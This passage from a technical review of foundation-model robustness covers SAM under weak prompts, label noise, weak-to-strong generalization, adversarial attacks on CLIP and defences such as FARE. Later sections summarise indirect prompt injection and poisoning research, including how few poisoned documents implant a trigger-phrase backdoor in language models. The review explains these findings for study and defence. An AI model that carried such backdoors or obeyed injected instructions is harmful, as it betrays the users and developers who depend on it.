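| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 74.3 (81.5) | 55.1 (69.8) | 65.6 (73.4) |
| Polyps seen through an endoscope (Kvasir-SEG) | 81.6 (85.9) | 62.3 (77.5) | 54.0 (81.6) |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 66.7 (81.6) | 53.4 (79.8) | 62.8 (80.3) |
| Camouflaged animals (CHAMELEON) | 51.3 (78.1) | 39.4 (85.9) | 45.8 (68.4) |
| Camouflaged objects (COD10K) | 66.3 (78.1) | 63.6 (78.4) | 40.0 (64.9) |

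On everyday photographs, a sparser prompt hurt SAM more than image corruption did. Its score fell by 19 percentage points when it was prompted with points instead of a box. Noise, blur, fog and other corruptions of the same photographs lowered its score by less than 8 percentage points on average when it was still prompted with a box.

Some of that drop may be unavoidable, because a point on a shirt can leave it unclear whether the user wants the shirt or the person wearing it. Even after fine-tuning on true masks, SAM scored 12 points lower with point prompts than with a box prompt.

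SAM scored 54.0% on polyps when prompted with a polygon and 81.6% when prompted with a box, even though a polygon gives it more information. Zhang and colleagues gave each polygon one corner for every 20 pixels of the object's perimeter. A round polyp with a perimeter of 600 pixels would get 30 corners, and a regular 30-sided polygon fills more than 99% of the circle around it. Real polyps are less regular, but returning the polygon itself as the answer would probably still have scored much higher than SAM did. SAM made poor use of a detailed prompt, so "weak supervision" is a misleading name for this failure.

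### WeSAM: adapting SAM with weak labels

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose WeSAM for developers who have images of a new kind and a weak label for each object, but no true masks and no access to SAM's original training data. WeSAM relies on self-training, which trains a model on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels.

WeSAM runs three copies of SAM's image encoder. The anchor is the original encoder, which stays frozen. The teacher and the student share a single set of weights, which training updates, and differ only in the version of the image they receive. Each training step goes as follows:

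1. The program makes two copies of an image. The lightly altered copy goes to the anchor and the teacher, and the heavily altered copy goes to the student.
2. All three branches get the same prompts, namely the weak labels, so each branch produces one mask per prompt.
3. The program rounds the teacher's mask to a yes or no for every pixel. The result is the pseudo-label for the student.
4. The program updates the shared weights to reduce the sum of three losses.

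The self-training loss compares the student's mask with the pseudo-label. One part of it, the focal loss, goes pixel by pixel and gives extra weight to pixels the student gets badly wrong. The other part is one minus the Dice score, which for two masks A and B is

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

Two masks of 1,000 pixels that share 800 have a Dice score of 0.8, although their IoU is only 0.67.

The anchor loss also uses the Dice score, to keep the student's and teacher's masks close to the anchor's. The contrastive loss averages the encoder's features inside each mask, then pulls together the teacher's and anchor's averages for the same object and pushes apart those for different objects, much as CLIP's training does with images and texts.

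The updates use LoRA with a rank of 4. On COCO with box labels, this gave 80.1%, better than updating the whole encoder (78.5%) or only the mask decoder (76.8%).

### Confirmation bias

The weakness of self-training is that its loss measures only agreement. If the teacher and the student both miss the same half of a polyp, the loss is small and the error stays. Worse, each update trains the model towards its current mistakes. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Zhang and colleagues measured it on COCO by leaving out parts of the method:

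| Losses used | Box | Points | Polygon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SAM) | 74.3% | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| Self-training | 58.9% | 32.5% | 55.0% |
| Self-training and contrastive | 63.0% | 22.9% | 56.9% |
| Self-training and anchor | 79.7% | 57.3% | 70.5% |
| All three | 80.1% | 62.1% | 72.3% |

(The points are random, which may be why SAM's baseline with points differs slightly from the one above.)

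Self-training alone made SAM 15 points worse with boxes than no training, even though every box was correct. A box shows where an object is but not its shape, so the model could still drift. The anchor loss accounts for nearly all the improvement with boxes, while the contrastive loss matters more with points. Anchoring only the student's masks gave 67.2%, while anchoring only the teacher's gave 79.3%, so the pseudo-labels seem to be what needs anchoring.

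Despite its anchor, WeSAM made large gains in some settings where the original SAM performed badly. The largest was on CHAMELEON with points, from 39.4% to 74.0%, although that test set has only 74 images. On polyps, WeSAM raised the score from 62.3% to 75.2% with points and from 54.0% to 67.4% with polygons.

The weak labels themselves helped. When the team replaced them with prompts from an automatic grid of points, the adapted model scored 76.2% with boxes and 47.6% with points, the latter below the original SAM.

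One reason to be careful with these results is that Zhang and colleagues computed all the "weak" labels from the true masks, for both training and testing. The boxes therefore fit exactly, and every point falls on the correct side of the outline. The experiments test coarse and sparse labels but not wrong ones, which tired annotators also produce.

Second, the gain depends partly on using the same kind of prompt in training and testing. Adapting SAM with boxes raised its score with polygons from 66.8% to 72.1% but lowered its score with points from 54.8% to 52.3%. Adapting it with polygons also lowered the score with points, while adapting it with points improved the scores with all three kinds of prompt. The distribution of prompts, like that of other inputs, can shift between training and use, so a developer who expects users to click should train with points.

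Tang and colleagues' OCRT builds on the same student, teacher and anchor arrangement and scores higher than WeSAM with all three kinds of prompt. However, WeSAM reached only 77.3% on COCO with box prompts in their rerun.

### A name as the prompt

SAM 3, a 2025 successor to SAM, accepts a more convenient kind of prompt. Given a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", it outlines every matching object. The phrase doesn't indicate where those objects are, so the model has to find them as well as outline them.

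Text prompts often fail completely on medical images. In *MedSAM3*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave SAM 3 the word "polyp" on Kvasir-SEG, and its Dice score was 0. Adding a box raised the score to 0.767, not far below the 0.824 of a U-Net, a standard medical network, trained on that dataset. With text alone, SAM 3 scored 0 on seven of the eleven tests on two-dimensional images and video, and it often outlined the lungs when given the word "liver".

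The wording of the prompt causes some of the failures. On a set of microscope images of cell nuclei, SAM 3 scored 0 with the prompt "nuclei" but 0.679 with "cell", slightly above the trained U-Net's 0.670. SAM 3 could evidently outline the nuclei but did not associate them with the word "nuclei". Users can't easily guess which synonym will work, and they can't tell from a score of 0 whether the images or the word caused the failure.

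Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Medical SAM3*, found the same pattern, with an average Dice score of 11.9% across seven medical datasets, including 0 on both polyp sets. They argue that many earlier medical tests of such models concealed the problem by supplying boxes drawn from the true masks. Such a box already gives the target's location, so the model only has to refine the edges. In a hospital, a clinician or another program would have to provide the box. This criticism applies to SAM's score of 81.6% on polyps with boxes.

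They then fine-tuned all of SAM 3's weights on about 65,000 images from 33 medical datasets, using only text prompts. The average on the same seven datasets, none of them used in training, rose to 73.9%, with 86% to 88% on polyps. The training images included other endoscopy pictures, so the model succeeded on new collections of a familiar kind of image, which fits the coverage explanation of CLIP's robustness. Liu and colleagues tried a lighter adaptation, freezing both encoders and training on four datasets, and reached only 0.144 on polyps with text alone. The two projects differed in both the amount of data and the number of weights trained, so we can't tell which mattered more.

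Aerial photographs are similarly difficult. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* tested SAM 3 using only the names of 20 classes, of the kind a map-maker might look for.

In a 2026 paper, SAM 3 scored 16.8 out of 100 on a detection measure that counts a box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. This was the best score among five general-purpose models, by less than a point. The paper concludes that the step from text to image limits all five.

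Camouflage is a different problem because the edge that SAM needs is barely visible. *DGA-Net* (2026) attributes the difficulty to low contrast and to the difference between camouflaged images and SAM's training photographs, and adds a depth map as an extra cue. *Modality-Agnostic Prompt Learning for Multi-Modal Camouflaged Object Detection* (2026) also starts from the premise that SAM still performs poorly on this task. *HFP-SAM* (2026) gives some indication of how well such modifications transfer to new kinds of images. Its modified SAM, built for marine animals, scored 0.912 on COD10K for structural similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without any training on camouflaged images, it scored 0.786, hardly better than the original SAM's 0.765.

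### Wrong labels in the pretraining data

Captions on the web often don't match their images, and nobody can check billions of them. In *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of such errors by adding them on purpose. They pretrained image classifiers on ImageNet with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels changed at random, and CLIP models on up to 27 million image-text pairs with the same percentages of captions swapped. They then adapted each model to other tasks, usually by training a linear classifier on its frozen features.

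On 14 tasks whose training and test images came from the same distribution, models pretrained with 5% or sometimes 10% wrong labels did slightly better on average than those pretrained with clean labels. More noise than that hurt performance. In object detection and segmentation on COCO, the gains ranged from zero to half a point.

There was no such benefit on shifted data. For example, when the team trained the classifier on photographs and tested it on sketches or clip art, accuracy fell with every increase in noise. A developer who compares pretrained models only on familiar data could therefore choose a less robust one. The pattern was the same with LoRA and full fine-tuning, but the differences were smaller, and full fine-tuning nearly eliminated them for the smaller network.

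Label noise lowered accuracy on the pretraining task itself. A ResNet-50 scored 80.0% on ImageNet with clean labels, 79.2% with 5% noise and 73.1% with 30%.

Chen and colleagues look for the cause in the models' features. They put the features of many images into a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂, and so on, which measure how much the features vary along each of a set of independent directions. If pᵢ is the share of σᵢ in the total, the entropy

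−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

is high when the variation is spread over many directions. Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.64, while shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have one of 1.09. Noise in pretraining raised the entropy and shrank the share of the largest singular value. The researchers' interpretation is that a few extra directions give a new classifier more to work with, until the model spends them on memorising errors. The dominant direction, meanwhile, holds what transfers best to shifted data, and it weakens from the start.

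This evidence is a correlation, so the team also tried to reverse the effect. Their method, NMTune, adds terms to the training loss that preserve the original features, spread out the variation and strengthen the dominant direction. With NMTune, models pretrained on clean labels became the best on familiar data too. On a large CLIP model trained on two billion image-text pairs from the web, NMTune raised average accuracy on shifted data from 66.9% to 70.5%. Adding a small network without the new loss terms already raised it to 69.5%, so the terms contributed about one percentage point.

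Most of the errors in these experiments were random, whereas errors on the web often follow a pattern. Chen and colleagues ran one test with errors confined to certain classes. A little noise still helped on familiar data, but it began to hurt at a lower noise level on tasks that involved those classes. Their largest dataset is also tiny compared with those used to train current models.

### A teacher weaker than its student

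The last kind of weak supervision arises when a model becomes more capable than the people who train it. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, which works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on true labels and used its accuracy as the ceiling for comparison.

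Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

In nearly every case Burns and colleagues tried, a student model trained to imitate a weaker teacher outperformed it. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. Their explanation is that the larger model has already learned most of what the task requires during pretraining, and the labels mainly indicate which task is meant. Theoretical work reviewed in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) includes a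 similar condition, that the model's internal representation should already be close to the one the task needs.

Results were much worse on the other tasks. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to the original worry. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap.

Students also learned their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. To counter this, the team added a loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they disagree with the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

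The confidence loss resembles the self-training that damaged SAM, but here the student also trains on the teacher's labels, which limit the drift as the frozen anchor does in WeSAM. The confidence loss did not help in every case, and it sometimes did harm when the two models were close in size.

Burns and colleagues point out that their experiment may be too easy. The pretraining text contains many examples of people doing these tasks well, whereas a model with superhuman abilities may have no such examples. Human errors may also be easier for a model to imitate than a small network's errors.

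### When the weak teacher meets unfamiliar data

In that work, the teacher labelled data of the kind it had been trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied teachers that label data unlike their training data. Their example is a radiologist who has to label scans from an unfamiliar machine. In the experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student was a linear classifier on top of a much stronger frozen network.

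On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the teacher scored 54.9%, the student 66.8% and the ceiling 74.5%, for a PGR of about 61%. When the teacher labeled corrupted photographs instead, the student ended up worse than the teacher on 11 of 19 types of corruption. Results were little better under three natural shifts: wildlife cameras in new places, tissue slides from a new hospital and satellite images from a different period. The average PGR was 1.8%.

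Jeon and colleagues propose a remedy, RAVEN, which trains the student on a weighted average of several weak teachers' predictions and learns the weights along with the student. This risks another form of confirmation bias, because an untrained student could put all the weight on whichever teacher agrees with it. RAVEN therefore begins with equal weights and only the examples on which all the teachers agree. By the end of training, the most accurate teacher usually had the largest weight, even though RAVEN sets the weights without true labels. With three teachers, the average PGR on the natural shifts rose, but only to 16.1%.

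Language models performed better. When judging product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, a student with 7 billion parameters recovered 30% of the gap without RAVEN and 86% with it. But the gap was only 4.4 points of accuracy. It was 1.9 points on a set of medical exam questions, so a change of 0.1 points in accuracy moves the PGR by about five points. The image results are firmer evidence because their gaps were 30 to 50 points.

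Most of RAVEN's teachers differed only in their random seed. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture how human experts differ. Experts who trained at the same hospital may all misread an unfamiliar scan in the same way, and weighting their labels differently would not correct the error.

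## Malicious attacks and adversarial fine-tuning

Unlike a new scanner or a tired annotator, an attacker causes errors deliberately, by searching for the change to an input that does the most harm. Average loss is a poor measure of this danger because a model can be right about almost every slight variation of a photograph and still be wrong about the one the attacker picks.

### Worst-case error within a limit

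An attack needs a limit to count as a failure of the model. Without one, the attacker could swap a photograph of a dog for one of a cat, and "cat" would be the correct answer. Let x be an image with label y, f the model and ℓ the loss. The attacker looks for the altered image z that achieves

max ℓ(f(z), y), subject to ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here ‖z − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the image, and ε is the limit on that change. An adversarial example is an image within this limit that the model mislabels. Researchers call the search the inner maximisation because adversarial training places it inside an outer minimisation, in which the developer adjusts the model to minimise the worst-case loss.

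Each pixel of a digital photograph has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. Under a limit of 2/255, the attacker can raise or lower each value by at most 2. A grey pixel with the values (128, 128, 128) could become (130, 126, 130). *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes changes of this size as completely imperceptible, but states that a user who paid close attention could notice changes at 4/255.

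Such small changes can greatly alter a model's output because they add up across many input values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. In a very simple model whose score is a weighted sum of those values, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01, moving each value by 2/255 in the harmful direction shifts the score by about 11.8. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about 0.03. Real networks are more complex, and researchers have proposed several other explanations of adversarial examples, but the arithmetic shows why a model that tolerates random noise may have no resistance to a deliberately chosen change.

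Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network. The usual approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then brings it back within the limit if needed. Any adversarial example it finds shows that the model fails on that image, but it may miss examples that a better search would find. Robust accuracy, the share of images that a model labels correctly under attack, is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

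### What the attacker controls

A threat model states what an attacker knows, what they can change, and by how much. In the pixel attack above, the attacker alters an input after the model has been trained. Most tests assume the attacker has the model's weights, which is realistic for CLIP because anyone can download them.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants examples in the training data before or during training, and may never see the finished model. The number of planted examples, or their share of the data, limits the attack. Every copy of the trained model carries the effect, which may stay hidden until an input contains a particular phrase.

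Attackers can target a language model through the text it reads. The attacker may be a user who tries to persuade the model to break its rules, or a third party who hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will process for someone else, which is called indirect prompt injection. Text has no natural counterpart to an imperceptible pixel change, so the limits set on an attacker usually concern where they can write and how much.

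Because these attacks differ, a defence against one may not work against another. For example, training an image encoder to ignore tiny pixel changes does not protect it against poisoned captions in its training data.

### CLIP under attack, and two defences

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the large version of CLIP that many other systems use as their image encoder. Its accuracy over 14 classification datasets averaged 73.1% without an attack and 0.0% under attack with a limit of 2/255. On STL-10, a set of ten everyday categories, accuracy fell from 99.3% to zero.

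Adversarially training CLIP from scratch would mean repeating its pretraining with an attack at every step. Adversarial fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model instead. Schlarmann and colleagues needed only two passes over ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the compute used for the original training.

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced the first of the two standard methods, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). It is supervised, so each training image needs a label. Let f_k(z) be the cosine similarity between the embedding of an attacked image z and the embedding of the text for class k. The loss for an image of class y is

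L_TeCoA = −log( exp(f_y(z)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(z)) ),

which is small when the attacked image is much closer to the right text than to the others. At each step, PGD finds a z that makes this loss large, and training then adjusts the image encoder to reduce it. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of such defences, standard adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the alignment between images and texts. TeCoA puts the texts back into the training. Mao and colleagues reported an average gain in robustness of more than 31 percentage points over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

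Schlarmann and colleagues identified two weaknesses in TeCoA. Its loss involves only the texts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so training can damage the match between images and other texts. The loss also depends only on an embedding's direction, so training can change the embedding's length, which harms larger systems that use both.

Their alternative, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor texts. If φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is a frozen copy of the original, the loss for an image x is

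L_FARE = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², subject to ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Training moves the embedding of the attacked image towards the embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean image. The unaltered image is also within the attack limit, so a small loss means that clean images roughly keep their original embeddings too. The frozen copy of the original CLIP has the same role as the anchor in WeSAM.

Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that keeping the embedding in place protects zero-shot classification. For any text, the change in cosine similarity is at most

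2 ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖.

If the original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, no similarity can change by more than 0.1. The predicted label therefore cannot change if its text's similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of every other text.

The table gives average accuracy on the 13 datasets other than ImageNet, which both methods used for training. (Without ImageNet, the original CLIP's clean average is 72.9%.)

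| Image encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 72.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE's advantage is mostly on clean images, where it scores seven points higher than TeCoA at either training limit. Its half-point lead in the bottom right corner comes almost entirely from PCAM, a set of tissue images with two possible labels. FARE scored about 50% there with or without an attack, which is what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. No attack can change such an answer, so uselessness counts as robustness. Without PCAM, the two methods tie at about 31%. (OCRT, which adds relations between objects to FARE's loss, gains another point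 or two.)

### Why some tasks lose more than others

The clean averages hide large differences between datasets. These are some of the scores on unaltered images:

| Dataset | Original CLIP | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech (everyday objects) | 83.3% | 78.4% | 84.7% |
| STL-10 (ten everyday categories) | 99.3% | 93.4% | 96.0% |
| Oxford Pets (breeds of cat and dog) | 93.2% | 76.1% | 87.1% |
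| Cars (car models) | 77.9% | 37.9% | 63.8% |
| Flowers (species) | 79.2% | 38.4% | 58.1% |
| EuroSAT (land use in satellite images) | 62.6% | 22.5% | 18.3% |

FARE slightly improved accuracy on Caltech but sharply reduced it on EuroSAT, where guessing among the ten classes would score about 10%. Training FARE with a lower perturbation limit of 2/255 did not avoid the problem, as it still scored only 25.4% on EuroSAT.

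The choice of training images is a likely cause. FARE preserves embeddings only for the images it trains on, and ImageNet consists mainly of ordinary photographs of objects, which are far more like Caltech's images than like satellite images of fields. If this were the whole explanation, training on more varied images should help.

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with a smaller CLIP model in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. Their method, AdvFLYP, continues CLIP's original training on attacked versions of a million web images, matching each with its own caption instead of a class name. Compared with TeCoA trained on ImageNet, it kept more accuracy on cars (45.0% against 34.1%) and on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories (48.9% against 40.1%). But on EuroSAT's satellite images, accuracy fell from 38.3% to 23.8%, slightly worse than with TeCoA. Varied training images alone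 were not enough to preserve accuracy there, though this doesn't rule out the explanation, because a million random web images may contain very few satellite pictures.

The tasks themselves are probably a second cause. The bound on cosine similarity protects a label only when the correct text scores well above the alternatives. The margin is large between "dog" and "aeroplane" but may be small between two species of flower, or between pasture and cropland, so a shift in the embedding that is too small to change the first prediction can change the others. A robust encoder also cannot rely on any cue that an attacker could erase within the limit, such as faint texture, which may be most of what distinguishes one kind of land from another. Neither paper isolates this effect, but it would explain why performance tends to suffer on the tasks with the finest distinctions.

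Adversarial fine-tuning also reduces accuracy under the natural distribution shifts discussed earlier. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with PMG-AFT, a variant of TeCoA that also keeps the outputs close to the original model's. Accuracy dropped from 29.7% to 12.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that mislead classifiers, and from 33.3% to 21.5% on ObjectNet. Testing on ImageNet alone would have missed these losses, because clean accuracy there rose from 59.8% to 61.7%. AdvFLYP scored only about a point higher than PMG-AFT on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

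Newer methods have improved the trade-off without removing it. In the same study, with attacks limited to 1/255, the full version of AdvFLYP averaged 55.8% on clean images and 37.7% under the strongest attack, compared with 51.4% and 32.2% for TeCoA. FARE had the highest clean accuracy, 59.5%, but averaged only 21.0% under attack. When the attack limit rose to 4/255, TeCoA and both versions of AdvFLYP scored below 5%, so their robustness did not extend far beyond the limit used in training. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight methods and reports that TeCoA has the lowest clean accuracy on nearly every dataset.

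### When the attacker knows the defence

Xing and colleagues' tests also show that robust accuracy can be misleadingly high when the attack used to measure it is too weak. One defence, TGA-ZSR, uses the class texts to steer the encoder's attention to the relevant parts of an image. Against PGD it scored 37.9%, above TeCoA's 33.8%. Against AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks with the same limit, TeCoA still scored 32.2%, but TGA-ZSR scored 0.07% because PGD had missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack found.

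A defence can make a model look safe by making the gradient useless as a guide, so that the search for an attack stalls. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed how to get around defences of this kind and set out a stricter test, the adaptive attack. The tester designs this attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works, and only the threat model restricts what the attack can do.

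The same paper recommends running many attacks and counting the most effective one for each image. If two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the test images, the model scores 50% against either attack alone but zero against someone who can try both.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats a test against an attacker unaware of the defence as useful only for a sanity check. The paper adds that an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, should nearly always do much better than one that ignores it. If the two do equally well, the tester should first suspect that the adaptive attack is weak.

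Many recent defences for CLIP still rely on the easier test, in which the attacker does not know about the defence. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a counter-perturbation to each incoming image before classification. In its main tests, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients but does not know about this extra step. The results of such test-time defences also vary widely between datasets. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compared eight of them. With the counter-perturbation, accuracy under attack was 35.8% on ImageNet but only 18.4% on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes. With another method, R-TPT, it was 60.0% on ImageNet and 82.1% on CIFAR-10.

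*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) observes that many academic evaluations use fixed attacks, while a resourceful attacker who knows the defence will optimise against it. The team therefore tested its defences for Google's Gemini models with attacks adapted to those defences.

### One public encoder, many targets

An attacker can sometimes fool a system without having its full weights. Many systems that answer questions about images consist of a frozen CLIP encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. Even if the developer keeps everything after the encoder secret, an attacker can use a public encoder to look for an image whose embedding is badly wrong. Every system that uses this encoder will then start from the same wrong embedding for that image.

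Schlarmann and colleagues showed that images altered to attack one model can also impair another, using OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which share a CLIP encoder but have different language models and connecting networks. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. LLaVA's score fell from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5 on images altered within 4/255 to attack OpenFlamingo. Images made to attack LLaVA itself lowered its score further, to 3.1. OpenFlamingo's score fell from 79.7 to 8.3 on images made to attack LLaVA.

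Bommasani and colleagues warned about this shared weakness in 2021. The experiment covers two open systems that use the same frozen encoder, and fine-tuning the encoder might weaken the effect. Relying on fine-tuning as a defence would be risky, however, because other researchers have designed perturbations on a pretrained model to work on its fine-tuned versions too.

Replacing the encoder with a robust one stopped attacks made against the original CLIP. With a FARE encoder trained at 2/255, LLaVA scored about 116 on the same altered images. When the attack targeted the system with the FARE encoder, the score fell to 31.0. The system was therefore far from immune, though it still scored ten times as high as the original did under direct attack.

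### Larger language models and new attack formats

Developers cannot train a model on every future attack, so the value of adversarial training depends on how well it generalizes to attacks not used in training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied whether it generalizes better in larger language models. They used two open model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), mostly as classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. Their attacks added a short string of text that did not change the correct answer. The attack success rate is the share of examples that the model got right before the attack and wrong after it.

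Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, one attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool and trained on a mixture of clean and attacked text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each round required more.

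In training, the hostile string always came at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues moved it to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the very beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected. They ran this last test only once per model because it took so much compute. Still, the difference is striking, since a person would hardly regard a string at the beginning as a new kind of attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models might eventually resist this attack too, but none of the models they tested did.

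They also compared the computation needed for attack and defence. Suppose a developer uses an amount of computation D for adversarial training, and an attacker needs an amount A to keep a success rate of 2%. For each model size, A grew roughly as Dˢ, with s below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, quadrupling D would only double A. The attacker therefore gained at every size if both sides doubled their computation. The results for larger models were more favourable to the defender, and if that trend continued, attack would eventually require more computation than defence. That is an extrapolation from one kind of defence and a few kinds of attack, mostly on classifiers.

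### Poisoned training data

Adversarial fine-tuning defends against malicious inputs to a trained model. Data poisoning is harder to defend against in one respect, because no one can read every document in a web-scale training set.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the clean data to teach the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase, in this case producing gibberish.

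The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or 0.00016%. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens would have taken about 260 million. In fine-tuning, a hundredfold increase in clean examples also made little difference.

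One reason may be that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. Training on clean documents also presumably does little to weaken the backdoor, because they never contain the trigger. Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they lack the trigger too, and without it the model behaves normally.

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

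Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied two of the missing steps, getting text into the data and making its effect last. They estimated by simulation that text added by outsiders to public web pages could reach about 0.13% of crawled documents and survive the usual filters. They then trained models on data containing trace amounts of text that favoured one company over a competitor. The resulting bias was about equally strong in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After instruction tuning on clean data, about 40% of the bias remained in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. Later training may therefore remove more of the bias in larger models, though a mild preference could be easier to remove than a backdoor that clean data never triggers.

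An attacker who wants to degrade a model in general faces a different calculation, because here the share of poisoned data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predict clean text after training on data with a poisoned share p. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was approximately

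Δ ≈ C pᵃ.

Simple theory predicts a = 2. The loss is flat at the best parameters for clean data, so a small shift in the parameters of size p raises it only by order p². Halving the poisoned share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed during training and with model size. The researchers attribute this to the long tail of rare but informative examples in language, because a model that learns from these also becomes more sensitive to poison.

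Nearly all of this evidence concerns the text that models produce. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that agents also take actions, and that earlier studies of pretraining poisoning did not test whether a backdoor could survive an agent's full training and trigger a harmful action.

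## Whether shift, weak supervision and attack are one problem

Tang and colleagues treat distribution shift, weak supervision and malicious attack as one problem. The case for doing so rests on two arguments, one about mathematics and one about what models learn.

### One formula

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on one distribution. A robust version minimises the worst average loss over a whole set U of distributions:

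min over h of ( max over Q in U of L_Q(h) ).

Researchers call this distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). U determines what the model has to withstand. If U contains only the training distribution, the formula reduces to ordinary training. If U contains every mixture of patients from five hospitals, training concentrates on the hospital with the highest loss.

Adversarial training fits the formula exactly. Here U contains every distribution within ε of the training data, and the distance between two distributions is the furthest that any single example must move to turn one into the other, with labels fixed. Every distribution in U therefore comes from moving each example by at most ε, and the loss is highest when each example moves to its own worst position within that range. Finding those positions is the inner maximisation of adversarial training. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves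 the equivalence.

Natural shifts, such as a change of hospital, are harder to specify because no formula describes them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a way to learn the set U from pairs of original and shifted images. A generative network takes an image and a list of numbers z and produces a changed image. U contains every image the network can produce while z stays within a limit. If the network has learned well enough, then for most real pairs, some z within that limit turns the original into a close copy of the shifted image. This method needs examples of the shift in advance, which aren't available in the open world.

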